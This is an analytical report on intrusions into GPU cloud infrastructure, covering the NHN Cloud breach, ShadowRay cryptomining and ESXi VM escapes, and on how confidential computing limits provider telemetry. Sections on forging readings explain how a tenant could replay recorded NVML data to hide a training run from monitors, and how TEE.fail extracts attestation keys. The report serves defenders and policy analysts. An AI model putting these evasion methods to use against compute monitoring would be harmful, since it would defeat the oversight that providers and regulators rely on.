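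Other providers would learn a lot from knowing which flaw the attacker used. If it was one of the September flaws, NHN Cloud had 60 days to install the fix before the first attempt, and a provider that had installed it would be safe from the same attack. If the flaw was new, an up-to-date driver would not have helped. KBY Technologies narrows the question slightly, because the notice attributes the attack to a driver and not to the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the separate program whose old flaw SemiAnalysis found on several clouds.

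About a week passed between the first attempt and the notice, but detection may not have taken that long. An alert may have gone off on 29 November, in which case the company spent the week investigating. Or something else may have raised the alarm days later, and investigators then found the first attempt in old logs. The public accounts fit either version. They also differ slightly on dates. KBY Technologies reports that the company confirmed the breach on 5 December, while 이 dates the notice to 7 December. According to ThreatRoundup, NHN Cloud was still trying to work out when the attacker got in.

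The company has disclosed two pieces of evidence, the malware and the outside traffic, but has not said which came first or whether either was the original alarm. None of the reports mentions GPU readings or Xid codes. Such records could exist, because a failed attempt to exploit a driver might well produce an Xid or crash the driver.

### What the intruder reached

NHN Cloud published two internet addresses linked to the attack and asked customers to search their firewall and network logs for them, going back to 29 November. The search is sensible but can't settle much. Traffic to one of the addresses doesn't prove that anyone stole data, and KBY Technologies points out that a clean search doesn't show that a customer was unaffected, because the attacker may have used other addresses.

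An intruder on a compromised hypervisor could also alter the memory or disk of a customer's VM, including its logs, without logging in to the VM. Flow records from a router or firewall elsewhere in the network would be better evidence, unless the intruder had reached those too.

The extent of the damage is still in dispute. Faisal writes that NHN Cloud said the content of services on the affected servers had been exposed. No other account of the notice includes this, so it needs confirmation. NHN Cloud has not said how many customers the intrusion affected.

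On 8 December the digital wallet company NHN PAYCO also announced a leak. The Korea Times' *Personal info of some 5.7 mil. digital wallet service users breached* (2026) reports that the leak affected about 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants, and included some resident registration numbers and photos of identity documents. PAYCO said important information was encrypted and the attacker did not get the decryption keys. It had detected the breach on 6 December, the same day as NHN Cloud's notice, and blamed malware that an unauthorized user had installed on a server.

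A day later, *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 ‘연쇄 경고등’* (차, 2026) reported that the breach at NHN Cloud had led to the one at its customer PAYCO. The Korea Times' account of PAYCO's announcement does not mention NHN Cloud. The dates and the malware are consistent with a connection, but PAYCO also said it had patched software vulnerabilities, so the attacker may have come in through PAYCO's own software. If the report is right, a flaw in a GPU driver contributed to the theft of data from millions of people who probably weren't GPU customers themselves.

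### Mining on exposed Ray clusters

Hijacking AI hardware can be much simpler. Ray is a popular open-source program for spreading AI work over many machines. Its job interface runs any code it receives, and for years did so without checking for a password. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability, because it expects owners to run Ray only on a network they trust. Many owners left the interface open to the internet anyway.

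In March 2024 the Israeli security company Oligo described a campaign against these clusters, which it named ShadowRay. Attackers had submitted their own jobs, installed mining programs and collected passwords and access tokens, including tokens for paid AI services. Oligo traced the activity back to September 2023. Because the flaw was disputed, many security scanners did not report it to the clusters' owners, which helped the attackers.

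None of this broke the boundary between tenants, so a hypervisor would have had no violation to block. Outside researchers raised the alarm that made the campaign public. Individual owners may have noticed earlier that their jobs had slowed down, but the public account identifies few victims and doesn't describe how they generally found out. It also gives no total for the attackers' earnings.

Oligo described a second campaign in November 2025. This time the attackers used hijacked clusters to find and infect others. They gave their programs names that resembled ordinary Linux processes, held processor use to about 60%, and hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring. Limiting the load reduces a miner's earnings, which these attackers evidently accepted.

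Work hidden from Ray can still show up in NVML readings, which come from the GPU itself, whichever program started the work. An owner could compare these readings with Ray's job list and investigate any GPU that is busy while Ray lists no job for it. Some of these cases would be harmless, since an engineer can start a program without going through Ray. An attacker with root access could also tamper with the NVML readings by replacing the tool that collects them.

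Network records can also help detect mining. A miner normally has to fetch tasks from a mining pool, a service that divides the work among many machines, and send back results. It can encrypt this traffic or route it through another server, but it can't eliminate it. A training cluster that keeps a connection open to an unfamiliar address for weeks is worth investigating even when its GPU readings seem normal.

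Hijacked compute can go unnoticed on a bill. A customer who rents 100 GPUs by the month pays the same whether they train a model, mine cryptocurrency or sit idle. The bill rises only if the hijacker rents more machines or the cluster adds them automatically when its job queue grows. A hijacker who wanted to stay hidden would use capacity that the victim had already paid for.

### Escapes from VMware's hypervisor

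Reports of attackers breaking out of virtual machines are much rarer than reports of mining. One case involves ESXi, VMware's widely used hypervisor, which can run NVIDIA's vGPU software. On 4 March 2025, VMware's owner, Broadcom, published fixes for three flaws that Microsoft's threat intelligence team had reported, and said it had information suggesting that attackers had already used them.

An attacker can combine the three flaws to escape from a VM. On ESXi, each VM has a host process, called VMX, that handles its emulated devices. One flaw leaks memory from this process, which can help an attacker find where code and data are stored. The second lets the attacker run code in VMX. ESXi confines VMX to limit the damage, but the third flaw lets code in VMX write to the hypervisor's kernel and break out.

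The attacker needs administrator rights inside the VM to begin. An intruder in a company's private data center has to steal those rights first, but every public cloud tenant has them from the start.

In its announcement, Broadcom did not identify the victims, say how many there were, or explain how Microsoft had discovered the attacks. The case shows that somebody had a working escape, but without knowing how it was detected, other providers cannot tell from it which record to watch.

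In January 2026 the security company Huntress described an intrusion it had stopped the month before, in which attackers used a toolkit that appeared to exploit the same three flaws. The attackers came in through a VPN, took over an administrator's account and ran the toolkit from inside a Windows VM. Dates in the toolkit's file paths suggested that its makers were working on it in February 2024, about 13 months before Broadcom's fix. A date in a file path is easy to fake, but if this one is right, some attackers could escape from ESXi VMs for a year before the public knew it was possible.

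The toolkit left a backdoor on the host that communicated over VSOCK, a direct channel between a hypervisor and its VMs. This traffic never reaches a network card, so a firewall cannot record it. At NHN Cloud, contact with outside addresses was among the main evidence, but an intruder who used VSOCK could control the hypervisor through a VM that already had a good reason to communicate with the internet. Only the host's own records would show the communication between that VM and the hypervisor.

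### What raised the first alarm

The table compares what is public about each case. "No role reported" means that published accounts do not mention the source, not that somebody checked it and found nothing.

| Case | Accelerator telemetry | Network traffic | Host logs or files | Bills | Outside reports | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHN Cloud, 2026 | No role reported | Contact with outside systems | Malware on hypervisors | No role reported | No role reported | Undisclosed |
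| ShadowRay, 2023–24 | No role reported | Helped researchers trace the attack | Mining programs and attackers' commands | No role reported | Oligo's research | Outside researchers, for the campaign as a whole |
| Second Ray campaign, 2025 | Attackers hid GPU use from Ray | Connections to attackers' servers | Disguised mining programs | No role reported | Oligo's research | Outside researchers, for the campaign as a whole |
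| ESXi flaws, March 2025 | Not relevant | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Not relevant | Microsoft's report to Broadcom | Undisclosed |
| ESXi intrusion, December 2025 | Not relevant | Backdoor avoided the network | Attack tools inside a VM | Not relevant | Huntress's investigation | Security company monitoring the victim |

No public account of these five cases credits accelerator telemetry with the first alarm, but this is weak evidence against the telemetry's usefulness. No accelerator involvement has been reported in the two ESXi cases. In one of the other three, the provider has not disclosed what raised the first alarm, and in another, the attackers deliberately interfered with GPU monitoring. None of the five cases involved TPUs.

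The cases are more informative about where attackers leave evidence once an investigation has begun. In four of the five cases, investigators found programs on a host and could use them to identify what the attacker was doing. A GPU reading could at best have shown that something was running.

### The intrusions that nobody publishes

Published cases are a biased sample of intrusions. Suppose attackers hijack GPUs in 100 customer accounts. GPU telemetry catches 60 of the hijackings within an hour, and the provider closes those accounts without telling the press. Outside researchers find ten more and write about them, and nobody notices the other 30. Someone who counted only published cases would conclude that outsiders catch every hijacking and telemetry none, even though telemetry caught 60 of the 100.

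The same ten reports would also appear if telemetry caught nothing and 90 hijackings went unnoticed. Because the public record would look the same in both cases, it can't be used to calculate a detection rate for any signal.

Published detection times are also a skewed sample, because a provider has little reason to announce an attack that it stopped in five minutes, and nobody can announce one that is still hidden. The first Ray campaign took seven months to detect, but that figure applies only to that campaign, and an average over published cases would be a poor guide to the rest.

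Oligo and Huntress sell security monitoring, so they tend to find attacks that their methods can detect, and they benefit when those attacks sound alarming. Their technical descriptions are still useful because other investigators can check the files and addresses they publish.

A victim's notice has different weaknesses. NHN Cloud had to help its customers look for damage, and the two addresses did that. It had less reason to describe how well its monitoring had worked, and early in an investigation it may not have known. Withholding a flaw's name can also be justified, since other attackers could use the flaw against providers that have not yet installed a fix. But other providers would most want to know which record first looked wrong and how long it took anyone to act. NHN Cloud reported the intrusion to the Korea Internet & Security Agency, which may get those answers even if the public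 doesn't.

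## What encryption hides from the provider, and whether telemetry can be trusted

Several outlets reported malware on NHN Cloud's hypervisors, where an intruder can usually read every VM's memory. Confidential computing aims to hide that memory from such intruders and the provider's own staff, but it also stops the provider from looking inside a VM for a cryptominer. A provider that sells confidential VMs has to rely more on readings taken from outside the VM, and it needs to know who could have forged them.

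Most of the evidence comes from manufacturers' design documents, which are reliable about what the protection should do but less so about how well it resists a determined attacker.

### A confidential VM with a GPU

The protection begins in the server's main processor, where Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV encrypts a VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot read.

The GPU cannot read this encrypted memory either, so it needs another way to receive data. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the usual method, in which the VM sets aside some unprotected memory called a bounce buffer. The driver in the VM encrypts the data with a key that it shares with the GPU and puts it in the buffer. The GPU copies the data out, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into its own memory, which the hypervisor cannot read. The hypervisor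 can read the buffer, but the data in it is encrypted.

The encryption also uses a counter that changes with each message. Without it, identical messages would look the same in the buffer even when encrypted, and an observer could learn from the repetition. The counter also prevents replay attacks, in which someone records a valid message and sends it again later. By then the receiver's counter has advanced, so the old message fails the check.

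NVIDIA's documented modes all use passthrough, and a VM can have up to eight GPUs. On Hopper servers, the eight-GPU mode gives all the GPUs to one VM and leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list added support for several confidential VMs on one server, each with its own GPU.

A customer still needs proof that the protection is on, because a dishonest provider could start an ordinary VM and call it confidential. Attestation provides this proof. Each GPU has a secret key built into the chip, which it uses to sign a report of its firmware and settings. The main processor signs a similar report about the VM. A program called a verifier checks both signatures and compares the reported versions with an approved list. If these checks pass, the customer's key server releases the key that decrypts the model.

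A compromised provider could approve its own machines if it also runs the verifier. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that customers of Confidential Space, a Google service for working on sensitive data, can now have Intel check the reports rather than Google.

Le, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that existing AI programs run on these GPUs without changes, but the proprietary systems underneath are complex. This complexity makes it hard for outsiders to check NVIDIA's description.

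### What the provider can still record

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe most of the losses in the table. The remaining signals survive because the provider measures them outside the VM.

| Signal | Ordinary VM with passthrough | Confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and data in the VM's memory | The hypervisor can read them | Encrypted |
| GPU performance counters | Available inside the VM | Off, except in a development mode |
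| GPU data from the server's management controller | Detailed | Basic health only |
| Power draw of the server | Available | Available |
| Volume and destination of network traffic | Available | Available |
| IOMMU faults | In the host's log | In the host's log |
| VM exits | Reason and the guest's state | Reason, but much less of the guest's state |
| Attestation results | Usually none | Available to whoever runs the verifier |

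With encryption, the provider's biggest loss is memory introspection, which Google's scanner for miners and rootkits relies on. NVIDIA also turns off the performance counters to prevent spying, but this matters less to the provider because the tenant already controlled them under passthrough. A developer can switch to a mode that turns the counters back on, but the attestation report shows when a machine is in that mode, so a customer's key server can withhold secrets from it.

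Customers lose some records too. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* page states that VMs with TDX or SEV-SNP (AMD's extended version of SEV) do not support kdump, a Linux tool that saves a copy of memory when the kernel crashes. A customer investigating an intrusion might want that copy.

The provider can still cut a VM's power or network connection to stop a suspected miner without reading the VM's memory, and NVIDIA's design does not try to prevent this. But the memory keys disappear when the VM shuts down, so cutting the power also destroys evidence that might have shown whether the suspicion was right.

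### Attestation as a security signal

A failed attestation can mean that someone has altered a machine's firmware or started a VM without protection, but it can also have a harmless cause. In October 2025, a firmware update changed the format of SEV-SNP reports on Google's cloud. Google Cloud's *Release notes* warned that programs written for the old format might break, and told users of one common library to update it. If hundreds of machines fail on the day of an update, the likely cause is a format change. A single machine that fails while identical machines pass is more suspicious.

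A successful attestation is also limited evidence that a machine is secure. The same release notes disclosed a vulnerability in Intel's TDX firmware in February 2026. A machine running the flawed firmware could presumably still produce a genuine report, and a verifier would accept it until someone removed that version from the approved list.

Attestation is also much better at revealing tampering than misuse, because it identifies the software a machine started with but not everything the customer does afterwards. Someone with a stolen password could rent a confidential VM, pass every check and then start mining cryptocurrency.

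### What Google offers for GPUs and TPUs

Google rents out two confidential GPU machines, one with an H100 and TDX and the other with an RTX PRO 6000 and SEV. The second became generally available on 7 August 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Release notes*. Each has a single GPU, and customers cannot join them into clusters, so nobody can currently hide a large training run in Google's confidential VMs. NVIDIA's eight-GPU modes would allow bigger jobs elsewhere.

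The RTX PRO 6000 machine also lacks SEV-SNP, which NVIDIA recommends. SEV-SNP protects a VM's memory from tampering by the hypervisor, but Google lists it only for an older type of machine without GPUs.

TPUs are further behind. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced a confidential TPU system on 9 November, when Google's list of configurations still ruled out attaching TPUs to Confidential VMs. The TPU 8tx combines Google's chips with AMD processors. AMD says that the processor checks each TPU's identity and settings before giving it direct access to protected memory, and that data stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit.

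TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that important security details remain unpublished. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* lists the system as "coming soon", without a price or shipping date. Until Google publishes more, outsiders can't tell which TPU readings the company would still receive.

*Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar system that Google has built for its own services. It runs Gemini models on TPUs for users' private requests. Administrators cannot log in to these machines, even in an emergency. By default, no monitoring data, logs or crash records may leave the protected area, and each exception needs a specific policy. For usage figures, Google receives only anonymous statistics. An outside auditor reviewed the design.

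This limit on telemetry is much stricter than most clouds have, but Google can accept it because it approves every program that runs on the machines, so it doesn't need power readings to detect mining. A provider whose tenants bring their own programs can't rely on such approval to rule mining out.

### Secrecy for customers, oversight for providers

Customers have good reasons to want this secrecy. The monitoring key that exposed every tenant's records showed that a provider with honest staff can still have insecure systems. A hospital or bank may also have a legal duty to keep data from outsiders, including the company that owns the servers.

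Some customers don't consider confidential computing sufficient. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains how Apple processes some of its users' AI requests on Google's servers with NVIDIA GPUs. In addition to confidential computing, Apple requires verification of all the software on the machine, from the firmware up, to guard against attackers who control the host. It also plans to publish the programs for outside inspection. Few customers have enough influence to get such terms from a cloud provider.

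Providers also have a reasonable case for keeping some visibility. If they could see nothing, a confidential VM would be an ideal place to mine cryptocurrency on a stolen account. Under some proposals for regulating AI, cloud companies would also keep records of large training runs and check what customers tell them. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a developer could split a training run across several clouds to stay below a reporting threshold. To detect this, each provider would have to recognise its part of the run.

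But a provider can pursue these aims without reading prompts or model weights. It mostly needs to know what kind of work a customer is doing and how much, so coarse readings look like a promising compromise.

### Do coarse readings protect privacy?

Rahman and Tajdari call their NVML readings "privacy-preserving" because a monitor sees no code, weights or training data. That is true, and the readings are far less intrusive than a memory scan.

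This is also a narrow idea of privacy, because the classifier relies on readings that reveal what the customer is doing. If a company trained on 2,000 GPUs from March to June and then switched to inference, a competitor with access to the readings could guess that the company was about to release a new model. The competitor could also estimate the model's maximum size from the amount of memory in use.

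Finer measurements reveal more. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 study in which Maia and colleagues worked out the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Sampling once a second misses much of this detail, but it still shows whether a tenant is training a model or running inference, which may itself be a commercial secret.

The readings reduce the conflict but don't remove it. A provider could reduce it further by sending the readings to a small program that reports only a verdict, such as "probably training", once a day for each job. The customer could inspect this program, and the provider would delete the readings after use. Google's anonymous statistics would protect customers even better, but totals across many customers can't show which account a thief has taken over.

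False alarms would be harder to resolve than in an ordinary VM, because the provider couldn't look inside and would have to ask the customer for an explanation. A customer that serves a standard model could answer with an attestation report showing that its VM started an approved program and allows no others, but this wouldn't be possible for a customer whose code keeps changing.

The compromise also depends on honest readings, and under passthrough the person under suspicion controls most of them.

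### Who can forge the readings

A tenant in a container on the provider's host can change the real load, for example by mixing inference with training, but cannot alter the host's records of it. Other tenants can do more, as this table shows. The table applies if the provider has closed the known gaps, such as an open connection to the DPU.

| Who might forge readings | What they can forge | What should remain reliable |
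|---|---|---|
| Tenant in a container | Nothing the host records | The host's GPU readings and logs |
| Tenant in a VM with passthrough | NVML and DCGM readings, Xid codes, the VM's own logs | Hypervisor logs, server power, network records |
| Bare-metal tenant with root access | All of these GPU readings, plus the server's kernel log, including IOMMU faults | Management controller, DPU, server power |
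| Hardware owner | Nearly everything, including power meters and network records | Reports signed with keys inside the chips, if the keys are still secret |

Forging telemetry can be easy because the tenant doesn't have to alter the GPU, whose firmware must carry NVIDIA's signature. A tenant could record a day of NVML readings while its GPU runs inference, then install a modified library that sends the monitor those readings in place of the true ones while the GPU trains a model.

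A provider can catch crude forgeries by comparing readings from different sources. If eight GPUs report 100 watts each while their server draws six kilowatts, the GPU readings are probably false. But training and inference can draw similar amounts of power, so a careful forger could choose numbers that match the total.

The hardware owner is the hardest party to check, and the owner may be the cloud provider itself. A regulator who wants to know whether the provider is secretly training a model, or a customer who wants proof that nobody has tampered with a server, can't rely on the owner's power meters.

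### Protecting and signing the readings

Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the readings are trustworthy, and they propose three protections. One is a path from the sensor to the monitor that the tenant or owner cannot change. For example, protected firmware on the GPU could read the sensor, so that the chip secures the value before any untrusted driver handles it.

The chip would also sign each reading with a key stored in its hardware. To prevent someone from resending old readings, the monitor would send the chip a new random number each time, and the chip would sign the reading and the number together. The monitor would reject any reading signed with an old number. Because each chip has its own key, the tenant also couldn't substitute readings from another GPU that is running permitted work.

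Finally, attestation would cover the monitoring software, including the classifier. Otherwise, somebody could leave the readings intact but install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

NVIDIA's GPUs already have some of the parts needed for trustworthy telemetry, including hardware keys, signed firmware, attestation and encrypted messages that resist replay. But Nertney and Mandakolathur describe signed reports about firmware and settings, not a signed stream of power or utilization readings. The encrypted messages don't fill that gap, because they protect the tenant from the host and run between the GPU and a driver that the tenant controls. A provider trying to detect misuse would still need protection from the tenant.

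A provider could offer the third protection now by requiring a fixed VM image that includes the monitor and denies the customer root access. Attestation would show that the customer had started this image. Many AI customers would dislike the restriction.

Even perfect signatures would not stop a tenant from disguising training by changing the real load. A hardware owner could also alter the circuit that measures a GPU's current, so that the chip signs a false number. Rahman and Tajdari suggest collecting readings at several levels, from the chip to the whole building, so that an evader has to disguise the workload at every level. This should work well against a tenant, but less well against an owner who controls every level, unless someone else installs and seals some of the meters.

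### Physical attacks on attestation

Attestation can be trusted only if its keys stay secret. In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from servers with Intel or AMD confidential computing. According to a description quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the attacker has to place a small device between a memory module and its slot and control the operating system's kernel. The equipment is cheap and the attack takes about three minutes.

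The device records encrypted data travelling to and from memory. These processors encrypt memory without a counter like the one NVIDIA uses for GPU transfers, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. TEE.fail used these repetitions to work out keys. It works on the DDR5 memory in current servers, whereas two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory.

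The attack also affects NVIDIA's GPUs, although it doesn't extract a key from them. GPU attestation depends on the GPU's confidential VM, so an attacker who can forge the VM's report can undermine the GPU's as well. The researchers say this lets attackers "run AI workloads without any TEE protections" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025; a TEE is a protected environment such as a confidential VM). A customer's verifier could approve the machine and release a model's key to it, even though the machine's owner could read everything.

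Intel and AMD published advisories but said their products aren't meant to prevent attacks that require physical access, according to SecurityWeek. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper is less clear. In it, NVIDIA promises protection against devices placed on memory or PCIe connections but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". TEE.fail uses a cheap device on a memory connection, which seems like the kind NVIDIA meant to stop, but the weakness is in the memory encryption that NVIDIA leaves to Intel and AMD.

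TEE.fail changes little for a provider monitoring its tenants, because a tenant who rents a server over the internet cannot open it. The attack matters much more to a customer that distrusts its provider, or a regulator that distrusts a data center's owner. A technician in the building might have the physical access it requires, though a remote administrator would not.

An attacker might not need access to the customer's server, because a key from a server the attacker bought could be enough to impersonate a genuine machine if the verifier checks only that the key came from Intel or AMD. Apple's arrangement with Google addresses this with a permanent record of every server that may take part. For components that could leak users' data, Apple also requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent companies. An attacker with one stolen key would still have to defeat the second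 company's chip and get a listed machine to take part.

The same problem could affect the TPU 8tx, which Google plans to let some customers install in their own data centers. According to TechRadar, Mark Lohmeyer, who runs Google Cloud's AI infrastructure, argued that the chip's protection lowers the risk from people with physical access. But TEE.fail demonstrated a successful attack on the generation of AMD processors that the system uses. Whether a similar attack would expose data on the TPUs depends on details that Google has not published.
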